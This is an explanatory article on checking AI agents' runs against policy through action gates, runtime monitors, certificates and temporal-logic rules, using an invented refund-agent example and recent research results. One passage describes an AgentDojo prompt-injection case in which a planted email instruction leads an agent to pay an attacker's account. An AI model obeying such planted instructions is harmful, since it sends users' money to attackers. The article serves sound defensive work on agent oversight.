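# Checking an AI agent's run against policy: action-by-action gates, whole-run verification and certificates

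## What is checked: agents, traces, obligations and certificates

An AI agent is a program in which a language model uses tools to carry out a task. It can look up records, send messages, change files or pay out money, and it chooses each step based on what the previous step returned. Checking an agent against a policy means comparing what it does with rules about what it may, must and must not do. A checker can do this before a step takes effect, during the run, or afterwards on a recording. The timing matters because an agent can pass a check on every step and still have broken the policy by the end of the task.

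### How an agent works

Anthropic's *Building effective agents*, a guide for developers, describes agents as language models that use tools in a loop, guided by feedback from their environment. It distinguishes them from workflows, in which a programmer has set the order of the steps in advance. A reviewer can read a workflow's code paths before it runs to see whether it can break a rule, but an agent's model chooses the steps during the run, so much of the checking has to wait until then. One use the guide describes is customer support, where an agent's actions can include issuing refunds.

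A tool is an operation that the developer offers to the model, with a name and a fixed form for its inputs. For example, a tool named `refund` might take a customer number and an amount. Anthropic's *How tool use works* describes the loop for calling tools. The application, which is the developer's software around the model, sends the model the user's message and the list of tools. The model replies with a structured request that names a tool and supplies its inputs. The application runs the operation and sends back the result with the conversation so far. The loop repeats until the model answers without requesting a tool.

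According to the documentation, "The model never runs anything on its own". The model requests an action, such as a refund, and the developer's code carries it out, so the code can check the request before the refund is paid. The exception is tools that Anthropic runs on its own servers, such as web search. These have usually run by the time the application receives the reply, which is too late for the developer's own check.

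A run is one execution of an agent on one task, from the request to the end. An action is anything the agent issues during the run that a program can check individually, that is, a tool call or a message.

### What the trace contains

The trace is the ordered record of a run's user and assistant messages, tool calls with their arguments, and tool results. Kekatos, Lekidis and colleagues (2026) define it similarly in *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents*. They leave out the model's internal reasoning, which their monitoring programs neither observe nor constrain. Such a check can therefore test a rule about the agent's motives only if someone can restate the rule in terms of what the agent did.

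Commercial products record roughly this. According to OpenAI's *Tracing*, the documentation for its agent dashboard, a recorded tool call includes the tool's name, arguments, result where available, start and end times, and whether the call completed or failed. But OpenAI uses "trace" for the steps within one turn, a single cycle of work, and "session" for the whole conversation. A trace here covers the entire run, however many pieces the logging software splits it into. The difference matters when a customer gets a refund and then writes again in the same session, which produces two OpenAI traces. If the policy limits what the agent may pay out over the whole task, a checker that reads those traces one at a time will restart its count at the second message. OpenAI also builds its traces only after a turn ends, so they can be used for later review but not for a check that has to stop a payment.

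The contents of a record limit what anyone can decide from it. In *Introduction to Runtime Verification*, Bartocci, Falcone and colleagues call any observation about a system an event and treat a trace as a finite sequence of events from a single run. They count choosing which events to observe as part of writing the specification. If the log records an agent's refund but omits the amount, no program can determine from the log whether the refund was too large.

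### A refund agent with five obligations

An obligation is one testable requirement of a policy. It can forbid something, limit it, require one thing to happen before another, or require that something happen. In an invented example used throughout, a shop lets an agent handle refunds under a policy with five obligations.

| | Obligation | What a verdict depends on |
|---|---|---|
| R1 | No single refund exceeds 200 euros. | The amount of that refund |
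| R2 | The agent verifies the customer's identity before any refund. | An earlier event in the run |
| R3 | Refunds in one run total at most 500 euros. | All the refunds in the run |
| R4 | A written notice to the customer follows every refund before the run ends. | What happens after the refund |
| R5 | Customers in like circumstances get like refunds. | Other customers and their runs |

One customer writes in, and the agent produces the trace below. The first two columns are the trace, shortened to the relevant events. A checker would have to work out the other two columns.

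| Step | Event | Refunded so far (euros) | Refunds without a notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Verify identity (the check succeeds) | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | Refund 180 | 180 | 0, then 1 until step 3 |
| 3 | Notice to the customer | 180 | 0 |
| 4 | Refund 190 | 370 | 1 |
| 5 | Refund 170 | 540 | 2 |
| 6 | End | 540 | 2 |

Every refund passes R1, since 180, 190 and 170 are all below 200. Every refund also passes R2, because the agent verified the customer's identity at step 1, before any of the refunds. Somebody who checked the refunds one by one against these two rules would approve all three.

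The run still breaks R3 because the three refunds total 540 euros, 40 more than the limit. After step 4 the total was 370 euros, which was within the limit. The refund at step 5 takes the total over, although it is the smallest of the three and would have been allowed as the first or second.

R4 fails for a different reason. The notice at step 3 covers the first refund, but the agent sent none after the second or the third. The breach consists of these two missing notices, not of any entry in the trace, and the agent could still have sent them until step 6.

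R4 also shows that a plain sentence can be ambiguous. It could mean that one notice sent after step 5 would cover both outstanding refunds, or that each refund needs its own notice. Bartocci and colleagues distinguish a property, which is a set of acceptable traces, from a specification, which is the text that describes the set, and they point out that a text in an ambiguous language may leave the property unclear. In the refund example, each refund needs its own notice. The run also fails under the looser reading, because no notice of any kind comes after step 3.

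R5 cannot be checked from this trace, because R5 compares customers and the trace holds only one customer's refunds. A checker would need the runs of other customers, facts about their circumstances, and somebody's decision about which circumstances count as alike. A fuller recording of this run would supply at most one side of the comparison.

### Monitors and their verdicts

Leucker and Schallhart's *A Brief Account of Runtime Verification* (2008) defines runtime verification as the branch of computer science that develops ways to check whether a run of a system satisfies or violates a given property. The field is older than AI agents. Bartocci and colleagues write that it grew out of a workshop founded in 2001, and that research on monitoring goes back much further. RV26's *Call for Papers* invited work for the 26th conference in the series, in October 2026.

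Runtime verification suits AI agents because it works on black boxes, and a large language model is close enough to one. Leucker and Schallhart described this advantage long before anyone built such agents. Model checking, an older technique, examines every run a system could produce, so it needs a model of the system. Runtime verification examines only runs that have happened or are happening, so it doesn't need one. A clean verdict applies only to the run that was checked and doesn't show what the agent will do in later runs.

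The central tool is the monitor, which Leucker and Schallhart define as "a device that reads a finite trace and yields a certain verdict". For an agent, a monitor is a program that reads the trace and gives a verdict on an obligation. A monitor for R3, for example, adds up the refunds and compares the sum with 500. An online monitor reads each event as it arrives during the run, while an offline monitor reads the recording after the run has finished. *A Survey of Runtime Monitoring Instrumentation Techniques* (2017) describes the trade-off between them. An offline monitor hardly disturbs the system, which only has to log its events, but it can reach a verdict only if the log holds enough information. An online monitor slows the system down because extra code runs alongside it, but it can report a violation while there is still time to limit the damage.

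An online monitor, unlike an offline one, has to give verdicts on a run that is not over. After step 4, for example, with 370 euros paid, the agent has not broken R3's limit, but "satisfied" would be the wrong verdict because the next refund may break it. Leucker and Schallhart argue that a monitor therefore needs at least three verdicts: true, false and inconclusive. They also say that it may report true or false only if no continuation of the run could change the answer, and that it must report the answer once every continuation leads to the same one.

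Under these rules, R3 is inconclusive through step 4 of the refund run and becomes false at step 5, because no later event can reduce the total of 540. Money the customer sends back would not count, since the limit applies to what the agent pays out. R4 is also inconclusive at step 5, with two notices outstanding, and becomes false only when the run ends. If the agent had sent all three notices before stopping, R4 would have become true, but also only at the end of the run, because the agent could have issued another refund before then.

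An obligation is history-dependent if its verdict on an action depends on what happened earlier in the run. For R2 the monitor has to remember just one fact, while for R3 it has to keep a running total. An end-of-run obligation, such as R4, requires the agent to do something later, so a breach is certain only when the run ends or a deadline within it passes. A per-action check covers one tool call or message, while a whole-run check gives a verdict that depends on the run as a sequence. R3 and R4 both need a whole-run check.

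### Gates

A gate is a check that can stop an action before it takes effect, whereas a monitor by itself only reports. In the tool loop, the gate runs after the model requests an action and before the application executes it.

Agent software now lets developers add a check before a tool call runs. In Anthropic's kit for building agents, a developer can register a function that runs after the model requests a tool and before the tool runs. The function receives the tool's name and arguments and returns one of four decisions: allow the call, deny it, ask a person, or defer it so that the application can resume the call later. GitHub's equivalent offers allow, deny and ask. For R1, the function needs a single line that denies any refund over 200.

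Every gate works online, but an online monitor may only alert staff after the money has gone. A gate can take earlier actions into account when it checks the current one. A gate that kept a running total would have refused the refund at step 5 and prevented the breach of R3. The missing notices are harder to catch, because the agent never requested anything that a gate on refunds or messages could have refused.

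### Certificates

Suppose the shop's auditor asks, months later, whether this run followed the policy. The agent may have ended the conversation by writing that it had followed the rules, but that message is just another part of the trace and doesn't prove that it did. A certificate is a checkable record that a stated trace meets stated obligations under a stated version of the policy. *No Certificate, No Execution* (Liu Yanglet, Wang and Capponi, 2026) similarly distinguishes a certificate, which is a structured witness that someone else can check, from a confidence score or the agent's explanation of its own conduct.

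In one scheme, an agent submits a proposed trace, which is a plan with its intended tool calls, approvals and evidence, and a separate mechanism certifies the plan before anything runs. The realised trace, the record of what the agent then did, has to conform to the plan. A certificate can also cover the record of a finished run, which is what an auditor wants. The two certificates support different claims, since a certified plan for one refund of 180 euros does not show that the agent issued only one.

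Each part of the definition helps prevent a particular misreading. For the refund run, an issuer could truthfully certify R1 and R2, with the three amounts and the position of the identity check as evidence. A reader who took the certificate to mean "this run followed the refund policy" would still be wrong, because the run broke R3 and R4 and nobody examined R5, so the certificate has to name the obligations it covers. It has to name the policy version because the shop may have lowered the limit in R1 since, and it has to identify the trace because the agent handles many customers and most of their runs look alike.

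The refund run raises three questions. The first is whether each action was allowed. The refunds were allowed under R1 and R2, and a gate could have established this before the shop paid. The second is whether the run as a whole was allowed. Under R3 and R4 it was not, and Liu Yanglet and colleagues prove in general that permitted actions can add up to a forbidden trace. The third is what anyone can prove about the run afterwards, which depends on what the shop recorded and whether an outsider has reason to trust the record.

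## How a run can break a policy when every action passes

The three refunds that each stayed under 200 euros but together exceeded 500 are an example of what Liu Yanglet and colleagues call trace non-compositionality, the general result that every action can be permissible while the trace as a whole is not. Here, "permissible" actions are a fixed set that the policy permits when each is considered in isolation, regardless of what happened earlier in the run.

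### Six queries under a limit of five

The proof uses the example of a protected database table, such as one that holds passwords. The permitted set contains every query to the table by an authenticated user. A privacy policy adds a limit on the whole trace, allowing each user at most five queries to the table within a given time window. If an authenticated user sends six queries within the window, each query is permissible, but the trace breaks the policy.

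Suppose the six queries are identical. A deterministic check that receives only the query must return the same answer each time, so it either allows all six or refuses all six, including the five that the policy allows. Rewriting the rule for single queries cannot fix this, because the sixth query differs from the others only in its position.

The proposition is only that such policies exist. Many obligations do compose, meaning that a run satisfies them if each of its actions does. For example, a run satisfies R1 if every refund in it is at most 200 euros. Liu Yanglet and colleagues list the kinds of rule that don't compose: query budgets, cumulative exposure limits, approval before execution, limits on what an agent may use data for, and duties to act at a certain time. Most written policies for handling money or personal data contain at least one of these.

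### Two bank runs with the same three calls

Counting is enough to check the query budget, but it doesn't help with two runs that Kekatos and colleagues describe from AgentDojo. AgentDojo is a public set of test tasks in which some of the text an agent reads contains planted instructions. In both runs, the agent reads the inbox, looks up past transactions and then sends money.

In the legitimate run, the inbox holds an invoice from a supplier. The transaction lookup returns the supplier's account number among those the customer has paid before, and the agent pays that account. In the attacked run, the inbox holds an email with a planted instruction to "pay the March difference". The lookup returns the same history, but the agent pays an account number that appears only in the email.

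Both transfers are well-formed requests to the same tool. The account numbers differ, but neither number shows whether the customer meant to pay that account. A check has to look at earlier results in the trace to find the number's provenance, meaning where it came from. Kekatos and colleagues turn this into a rule that flags a transfer to any payee who has not already appeared as a sender or recipient in account data. The rule flags fewer harmless runs than one that flags every transfer, but it also catches fewer attacks. It would still flag an honest first payment to a new supplier.

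They check the rule with a monitor for temporal logic, a formal language for statements about the order of events. They acknowledge that an ordinary rule engine could do the same check if it stored the necessary state, but argue that temporal logic makes the policy easier for other people to read and reuse. Either kind of program can tell the two bank runs apart because it can use the history.

*SafetyDrift* (2026) gives the example of an agent that reads an internal document containing credentials and then sends an email. Each action is safe on its own, but the sequence is a data leak. The paper concludes that per-step monitors "fundamentally" cannot detect this, which is true of the monitors it describes because they evaluate each action independently. A gate that stored one yes-or-no value, whether the agent had read credentials, could refuse the later email, but it would also refuse harmless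 emails unless it checked their contents.

### Four causes of the gap

In these examples, the check has no record of what came before. Action checks can also miss a breach for reasons that a better record of the run wouldn't fix.

| Why the action checks miss the breach | Example | What is needed |
|---|---|---|
| The check has no record of earlier events. | The sixth query, the attacker's account, R3 | A record of the run so far |
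| The obligation concerns something the agent has yet to do. | R4 | The later action itself |
| The rule compares this run with others. | R5 | The other runs, and a decision about which cases are alike |
| The check is sometimes wrong. | A 1% error rate over 50 actions | Fewer errors |

Some rules that reach beyond one run still depend on what the checker remembers. *Runtime Governance for AI Agents* (Kaptein, Khan and Podstavnychy, 2026) gives the example of a bank that has to keep its advisers and traders apart. An agent that has seen data from one side must not deal with the other, but one agent's own path might not reveal that a barrier is active. The paper's checker therefore has a store of facts shared between agents.

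### When memory closes the gap

A gate with a complete record of the run can enforce a large class of policies action by action. Under these policies, which computer scientists call safety properties, every beginning of an allowed run is also allowed, so once a run breaks the policy, nothing that happens later can repair it.

A gate can store the run so far and permit a proposed action only if the run would still be allowed with that action added. The empty run is allowed, and each permitted action keeps the run allowed, so the run is allowed at every point, including its end.

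The gate also never blocks an action in a run that the policy allows. If the complete run is allowed, so is each of its beginnings, and the gate therefore permits every action. For these policies, checking each action together with the history before it gives the same result as checking the whole run. The results can differ only when the action checks don't include that history.

The argument fails if an allowed run has a forbidden beginning. The gate has to permit or refuse the actions in that beginning before the rest of the run has happened. If it permits them all, the agent may stop there and leave the policy broken. If it refuses one, it blocks part of a run that the policy allows.

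Ray (2026), in *What Can Be Enforced?*, proves both directions for gates on tool-using agents. A gate enforces a policy if it lets no forbidden run through and changes nothing in an allowed one. Ray's theorem explicitly requires a condition that is implicit in the short argument, that the gate can compute from the facts available to it whether the beginning of a run is allowed. For a rule such as "never email personal data to an unapproved recipient", the theorem assumes a correct judgement of whether the text contains personal data, but in practice a fallible classifier makes that judgement. The short argument also assumes that only the agent's actions can break the policy. A search can bring forbidden data into the run, and the gate has to decide whether to refuse the search request before anyone knows what the search will return.

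R3 meets the condition. Refunds are positive amounts, so if they total at most 500 euros at the end of a run, they total at most 500 at every earlier point. The gate needs only the running total, not the full record. At step 5 of the refund run, it would refuse the 170 euros but still permit a refund of up to 130. Ray's example is a daily cap on transfers to each recipient, for which the gate keeps one counter per recipient per day.

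Kaptein and colleagues apply the same simplification more generally. They define a policy as a function of the agent, its path so far, the proposed action and the shared facts, and then replace the path with a few stored values, such as whether a person has given approval. The gate can update these values after each step without rereading the run. The payee rule needs somewhat more storage because the gate has to keep every payee that a lookup returned.

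The wording of R3 matters, though. If the shop subtracted money that customers sent back, a run could reach 540 euros in refunds, recover 40 and finish within the limit. The run would then be allowed even though it had exceeded the limit partway through, and the gate would have to refuse a refund that might have turned out to be acceptable.

R4 as written fails the condition. A run that verifies the customer, refunds 180 euros and sends a notice is allowed, but the same run without the notice is forbidden. When the agent requests the refund, even a complete record of the run so far can't show the gate whether the notice will follow. Ray uses almost the same rule, that a confirmation must eventually follow every payment, to show the limits of gates. The gate can't retract a payment once it has gone out, and refusing it would block the compliant sequence of payment and confirmation. *How Strongly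 Should Task State Influence an LLM Agent?* (2026) recounts that monitors able to hold back and insert actions have been known since the early 2000s to enforce more policies than monitors that can only stop a run.

The shop could replace R4 with a stricter rule that a gate can enforce, such as forbidding another refund while a notice is outstanding. This would have stopped the refund at step 5 and left one missing notice instead of two. It would also block an agent that meant to issue two refunds and then send both notices, and it would not ensure that the agent sends the notice for the last refund in a run.

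### Putting the history into the action check

*A Policy Algebra for Trust-Preserving Agentic AI Execution* (Tripathi, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) defines a run as reliable if every action in it satisfies ten conditions, which cover matters such as the user's identity, the data involved, the remaining budget, human approval and the audit record. This definition seems to contradict non-compositionality, the idea that a run can break a policy even when every action passes.

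The two papers differ in what information an action check uses. Under Tripathi and colleagues' definition, each check reads the current state, including the remaining budget and the approvals the agent has obtained, so the sixth query fails because the budget is zero. Under Liu Yanglet and colleagues' definition, the check reads only the query, and the query passes. Both approaches would reject the run, and they differ only in whether every action in it counts as having passed.

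They also agree that something has to keep a record of the run so far. Tripathi and colleagues call the security of agents "a path property" and have the software re-evaluate the policy as budgets and approvals change. Liu Yanglet and colleagues write that a certifier cannot enforce a five-query budget unless it keeps count, and for long workflows they propose certifying the run so far before each irreversible step. A vendor who says a product "checks every action" could therefore mean either design, so a buyer has to ask which state the check reads and what updates it.

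Obligations about the future are harder to fit into this definition. Tripathi and colleagues include one, that a run must not spend its whole budget without leaving something usable behind, such as a draft or a saved checkpoint. They turn this into an action check by holding money in reserve. An action that produces no output passes only if the cost so far, the cost of the action and an upper limit on the cost of producing an output afterwards add up to no more than the initial budget. With a budget of 10 euros, 6 already spent and 2 reserved for a draft, an action that costs 3 fails and one that costs 2 passes.

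Their theorem shows that the agent will always have enough budget left to attempt an output, but not that the attempt will succeed, which depends on the output tool and the storage. A simpler version of the scheme, based on spending thresholds, has an explicit failure result for a run that uses up its budget and produces nothing. For R4, a gate could similarly refuse any refund that would leave the agent without the means to send a notice, but the agent would still have to send it.

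A check that reads the state also depends on the state being correct. Tripathi and colleagues split the chance of allowing an unsafe action into two parts: the chance that the gate's information about the situation is wrong, and the chance that the gate decides wrongly when its information is correct. Their proofs address only the second. In the bank example, if the gate's records wrongly listed the attacker's account as a known payee, the gate would apply the payee rule correctly and still allow the transfer.

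### How small errors accumulate

Even a policy that raises no problem of memory or timing can fail over a long run, because the agent or the checker makes occasional mistakes. If each of n actions has the same probability p of an error, and the errors are independent, the probability of at least one error is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

If each action has an independent 1% chance of error, the chance of at least one error in 50 actions is 1 − 0.99⁵⁰, or 39.5%. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) calculates that at the same error rate, the chance of an error-free run falls below one half at 69 steps.

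The formula also applies to a gate's false alarms. A gate that wrongly blocks 0.5% of harmless actions interrupts 18% of clean 40-action runs. For missed violations, Ray replaces p with the share of actions that are violations multiplied by the share of violations the gate misses. If one action in ten is a violation and the gate misses one violation in ten, p is again 1%, and 39.5% of 50-action runs contain a violation that got through. Ray notes that this calculation does not cover runs where a block changes what the agent proposes next.

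Independence is a strong assumption. If every action still has a 1% error rate but all the errors fall in the same few runs, as few as 1% of 50-action runs contain an error. If no run contains more than one error, the figure is 50%. That upper limit, the number of actions multiplied by the error rate, holds however the errors depend on one another. A designer can therefore keep the chance of an unsafe 50-action run below 5% by keeping the chance of a miss at each action below 0.1%.

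### What happened in 1,440 investment memos

*LLM-Generated Investment Research Memos Need Validation* (Luo, Gong and colleagues, 2026) measured accumulation in factual claims rather than in policy compliance. Four AI systems wrote 1,440 memos on 30 companies over 12 quarters, using only each company's official documents for the period. A program extracted 77,272 claims from the memos and compared them with the same documents. It labelled a claim "refuted" only if the documents directly contradicted it.

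Across the systems, between 1.17% and 1.77% of claims were refuted, but between 36.94% and 41.11% of memos contained at least one refuted claim. The predicted shares in the table come from applying the formula for independent errors to each system's refutation rate and average number of claims. Luo and colleagues give this formula but decline to use it for prediction because they think errors may cluster.

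| System | Claims per memo | Claims refuted | Memos with a refuted claim, predicted | Memos with a refuted claim, observed | Refuted claims per affected memo |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Codex | 63.2 | 1.77% | 67.6% | 36.94% | 3.02 |
| Claude | 49.8 | 1.28% | 47.3% | 40.56% | 1.57 |
| DeepSeek | 48.4 | 1.17% | 43.4% | 40.28% | 1.41 |
| Qwen | 53.3 | 1.19% | 47.1% | 41.11% | 1.54 |

For Codex, the prediction is nearly twice the observed share, while for the other systems it is 3 to 7 percentage points too high. Codex's errors cluster much more than the other systems' do, partly because a memo can repeat the same mistake. Its affected memos contain about three refuted claims each, compared with about 1.65 if errors were independent, and 25 of its memos contain six or more. Codex's memo on Home Depot, for example, says in three sections that the company did not disclose its comparable sales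 growth, although the earnings release gives a 0.8% increase. As a result, Codex has the highest error rate per claim but the lowest share of affected memos, so neither figure can substitute for the other.

Human reviewers confirmed 188 of 200 "refuted" labels, which suggests that most of the contradictions are real. The number of errors the program missed is unknown, because the paper describes an audit of claims labelled "verified" but has placeholders where the results should be.

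The memos also differ from the query budget because a wrong sales figure is wrong whatever else the memo contains. Checking each claim perfectly would therefore find every error, whereas doing the same for each query would still pass all six. Luo and colleagues write that their findings are not a direct instance of the result about traces.

Errors cluster in agents' actions too. *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (2026) reports that in software engineering tasks an agent's next step is wrong 3.0% of the time after a correct step and 40.4% of the time after a wrong one. If those rates held throughout, about 4.8% of steps would be wrong. At that rate, 63% of 20-step runs would contain at least one error if errors were independent, compared with 47% if they clustered in this way. Part of the clustering may occur because harder tasks produce more errors at every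 step.

*APIFlow-Bench* (2026) compared the independence formula with agents' results on chains of dependent tasks. For chains of 20 parts, the formula predicted that 41.4% would pass, and 74.4% did. Some of the difference comes from the grading, which doesn't recheck every earlier part of a chain, but *APIFlow-Bench* also finds that a model that handles the early parts tends to handle the later ones. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of agents on long tasks, calls independent compounding "a useful null model, not an empirically confirmed law". It finds that runs tend either to go well or to derail badly, and that nobody can yet reliably predict which. The average error rate per action is therefore a poor guide to how many runs will fail, and finding that number requires counting failures over whole runs.

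## Writing a policy as obligations a program can check

To count failed runs, a program has to decide whether each run failed, but policies are usually written in English. Somebody has to translate each sentence into an obligation that gives a definite verdict on every trace. Gates, monitors and certificates then apply that obligation as written, so a mistake in it affects them all.

### From a sentence to an obligation

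A retail policy in τ-bench, a public set of simulated customer-service tasks, requires the agent to "confirm the user ID by email or name+zip before proceeding with any task". In *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents*, Kamath, Zhang and colleagues (2025) turn this requirement into a rule a program can check.

The writer of such a rule has to decide which events it concerns, which objects those events share, what order they must come in, how much time may pass between them and which exceptions apply. This rule concerns a successful user lookup by email and a request for an order's details. The lookup has to come first, with no limit on the time between them. The user it found must also own the order, a condition that the policy sentence doesn't mention. Without this condition, customers could confirm their own identity and then read somebody else's order.

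The rule is narrower than the sentence in other respects. It accepts only the email lookup, so by itself it would block a customer whom the agent had confirmed by name and postcode, and it protects one tool rather than "any task". A second rule, on where refunds may go, is too loose. The policy allows the original payment method or an existing gift card, while the rule accepts any payment method whose identifier contains "gift_card". Kamath and colleagues call this a faithful translation, which is true only if the refund tool itself rejects cards that don't exist or belong to someone else.

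### What each kind of obligation needs

Obligations differ in what the checker has to know.

| Kind | Example | What the checker needs |
|---|---|---|
| Action-local | R1, the limit on a single refund | The action's arguments |
| Relational | R2, identity check before refund | Earlier events, and identifiers that link them |
| Timed or counted | R3, or an identity check at most 15 minutes old | A running total, or reliable timestamps |
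| End-of-run | R4, a notice for every refund | A list of open duties, and a signal that the run has ended |
| About the meaning of text | "The notice explains the reason for the refund" | A person, a model or a classifier to judge the text |

One obligation can belong to several kinds. R4 is also relational because the checker has to know which refund a notice concerns.

A checker can misjudge an obligation about meaning even if the trace is complete and correct, so it helps to separate the part that needs judgement from the part that doesn't. The trace shows whether the agent sent a notice for the second refund, but deciding whether the notice explains the reason takes judgement. *Don't Make Models Guess Security and Safety* (2026) finds that most existing agent benchmarks specify no verifiable safety or security requirements. Where benchmarks do specify them, simple rules can enforce many,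 but some still need a model's judgement.

### Temporal logic

Temporal logic is a notation for exact statements about order and time. The basic version, linear temporal logic, dates from a 1977 paper by Amir Pnueli. Its formulas start from statements that are true or false at each step of a trace, such as "the agent pays a refund". The ordinary logical operators "not" (¬), "and" (∧) and "if … then" (→) combine these statements, and the temporal operators refer to other steps.

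| Operator | Name | True at a step if |
|---|---|---|
| G p | always | p is true at this step and at every later one |
| F p | eventually | p is true at this step or at some later one |
| O p | once in the past | p is true at this step or at some earlier one |

In the refund run, "F notice" is true at steps 1 to 3 and false from step 4 on, because the only notice comes at step 3. "O verified" is true at every step, because the identity check succeeded at step 1. An obligation usually begins with G, because otherwise it would apply only to the first step.

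Pnueli's logic describes runs that never end. *Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts* (Xiao, Liu and Nuzzo, 2026) uses a version for finite traces, in which anything that must happen "eventually" must happen before the run ends.

Linear temporal logic cannot require two events to concern the same customer. If the agent verified Anna and then paid Ben, the formula G (refund → O verified) would still be true. First-order temporal logic adds variables and "for every" (∀), so a formula can require the agent to have verified the customer it pays. Metric temporal logic adds time bounds. For example, O≤15min verified(c) is true only if the check on customer c succeeded within the last 15 minutes. Metric first-order temporal logic has both.

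Let refund(r, c, a) mean that the agent pays refund number r, of a euros, to customer c. The first four obligations then look like this:

| | Formula | In words |
|---|---|---|
| R1 | G ∀r,c,a (refund(r, c, a) → a ≤ 200) | Whenever the agent pays a refund, the amount is at most 200. |
| R2 | G ∀r,c,a (refund(r, c, a) → O verified(c)) | Whenever the agent pays a refund, it has already verified that customer. |
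| R3 | G (total ≤ 500) | At every step, the refunds so far add up to at most 500. |
| R4 | G ∀r,c,a (refund(r, c, a) → F notice(r, c)) | After every refund, the agent eventually sends that customer a notice about that refund. |

R3 needs ordinary code outside the formula to maintain the total, because none of the operators above adds up amounts. Xiao and colleagues handle counts and totals this way. Their monitor updates a counter at each event, and the formula only compares the counter with a limit.

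An online monitor can check R2 by looking for its violation pattern, refund(r, c, a) ∧ ¬O verified(c), a refund to a customer the agent has not verified. The pattern refers only to the present and the past, so the monitor can evaluate it immediately. R4 has no such pattern until the trace records the end of the run.

R5 cannot be written as a formula of this kind because it compares customers. A formula over one trace always gives that trace the same verdict, but under R5 a refund of 50 euros for a late parcel is acceptable if other customers with late parcels also got 50, and unacceptable if they got 150.

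### A translation error that hides two missing notices

Suppose a developer writes R4 as a check for the end of the run:

G (end → (O refund → O notice))

In words, if the agent has paid a refund by the end of the run, it has also sent a notice. The formula is well formed and sounds like R4, but R4 requires a notice for each refund. By step 6 of the refund run, the agent has paid a refund and sent a notice (at step 3), so the monitor reports that the run satisfied the obligation. But the run breaches R4, because the second and third refunds never got a notice.

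The formula is wrong because it doesn't connect each notice with its refund. A version with refund numbers would detect both missing notices, but it would still accept a notice that the agent sent before paying. A test on a run with one refund and no notice would not reveal the mistake, since the wrong formula and the right one both reject that run.

### Forms in use

Temporal logic is one of several ways to write a policy for a program.

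| Form | Main advantage | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Rule language | Reviewers can read the rules and search them for contradictions | Many rule languages look at one request at a time |
| State machine | Each event needs only a small update | Every fact to remember multiplies the number of states |
| Temporal logic | It expresses order, deadlines and later duties directly | Few policy owners can read it |
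| Generated code | It can express any calculation | Somebody has to check the code |
| Plain language given to a model | It needs no translation and can cover the meaning of text | Verdicts can vary, and every check costs a model call |

A developer writes the conditions for allowing or denying a request in a rule language, and a rule engine applies them. Cedar, a rule language from Amazon Web Services, keeps no memory between requests. *Autoformalization of Agent Instructions into Policy-as-Code* (Mondl, Maisel and Brock, 2026) names this as a limitation for tasks that depend on the order of actions. A developer can work around it by sending the relevant history with each request.

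Datalog, a database query language, can follow chains of dependence. In *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems*, Palumbo, Choudhary and colleagues (2026) use it to block an email to an outsider if its content depends on both a sensitive file and an untrusted document, however many steps separate the email from those sources. Xiao and colleagues point out that these Datalog rules can require an earlier event but not a later one, so they cannot express R4.

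A state machine holds one current state and updates it at each event. For a single customer, R2 needs two states, "not verified" and "verified", and a refund in the first state is a violation. Every finite-trace formula in linear temporal logic has an equivalent state machine, so a policy author can write the formula and have software derive the machine. Workflow graphs are a related form that lays out the permitted orders of steps.

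*LEANGUARD* (Sankar, Ganguly and colleagues, 2026) expresses policies as code in Lean 4, a programming language in which a computer can check proofs. In customer-service tasks with five Qwen models, agents without the guard made at least 33 calls that the Lean policy forbids, and agents with it made none. This result concerns enforcement of the Lean policy, which could still differ from the written policy it encodes. *NOMOS* (2026) describes a similar gap in VeriGuard, which verifies its policy code in advance but uses a language model during the run to fill in the code's inputs.

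The last option is to skip the translation. The guard model in *AgentPolicyForge* (2026) receives the policy, the user's request, the proposed call, the tool's description and the visible state, and decides whether to intervene. Checking every call with a model makes runs take longer. *NOMOS* measured a 74% increase in average running time for its reimplementation of one such design.

Xiao and colleagues compared these approaches on SOPBench, a benchmark of customer-service procedures, with Gemini 2.5 Flash as the agent.

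| How the agent gets the procedure | Permitted tasks completed | Forbidden tasks blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Not at all | 91% | 32% |
| As text in its prompt | 64% | 94% |
| Through a second model that judges each call | 24% | 98% |
| Through compiled temporal rules | 90% | 98% |

The second model blocked as many forbidden tasks as the compiled rules did, but it also stopped most of the permitted ones. With the procedure in the prompt, the agent completed 87% of permitted tasks when procedures had one or two constraints, but only 18% when they had ten or more. The comparison favours compiled rules because SOPBench supplies each procedure as a structured graph of constraints, which a company starting from a policy document would have to produce first. Stronger agents than Gemini 2.5 Flash may also follow a prompt better.

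### How well models translate policies

Language models can now do much of this translation, but they are better at producing valid formulas than correct ones. In *NeuroNL2LTL* (2026), a specialised system translated English into linear temporal logic, and 93.7% of its formulas were well formed, but only 27.8% meant the same as the reference. The best general model in the comparison, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, matched the reference's meaning 15.4% of the time, though it dates from 2024.

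Newer models do much better on some requirements. *Automatic Translation of Unstructured Requirements into Linear Temporal Logic* (2026) reports near-perfect results on most of its requirements, with only a few examples in the prompt. The models kept failing on a few, including one under which only the person who started a call can talk and everyone else can only listen. Their formulas for it often covered the speaker or the listeners but not both. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026), a survey of 38 studies, found none with a semantic error rate below 10% on open-ended tasks.

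Results for whole policies are harder to interpret. Mondl and colleagues had a model translate an 88-rule policy for medical-records agents into Cedar. Earlier researchers had coded 23 of those rules by hand. One program checked the syntax and looked for contradictions, and a second model compared the Cedar rules with the policy text. The new rules blocked 167 of 300 recorded runs that had violated none of the 23 hand-coded rules, which Mondl and colleagues attribute to broader coverage. However, 86 of those 300 runs tried to change a record as part of an ordinary task rather than an attack, and the new rules blocked 85 of them, only one fewer than a rule refusing every change would have blocked. The experiment did not measure whether agents could still do their work under the new rules.

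Palumbo and colleagues had a model translate an airline's customer-service policy ten times, then ran agents under each version on tasks that the translation process had not seen. Agents completed every trial under three of the ten versions, as they did under a hand-written version, but completed 53% under the worst. Yet during construction, all ten versions had matched a model judge on every recorded decision.

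Most of the failures in the latest five versions came from one misreading of the airline policy. The policy allows cancellations on several grounds, and the customer's reason matters only when the claim is based on travel insurance. The faulty versions required an accepted reason for every cancellation. The recordings used to build the rules contained three attempted cancellations, all of which the judge had labelled violations, so a rule that refused every cancellation would have matched the judge's labels. A set of test runs therefore needs examples that the policy allows as well as examples it forbids.

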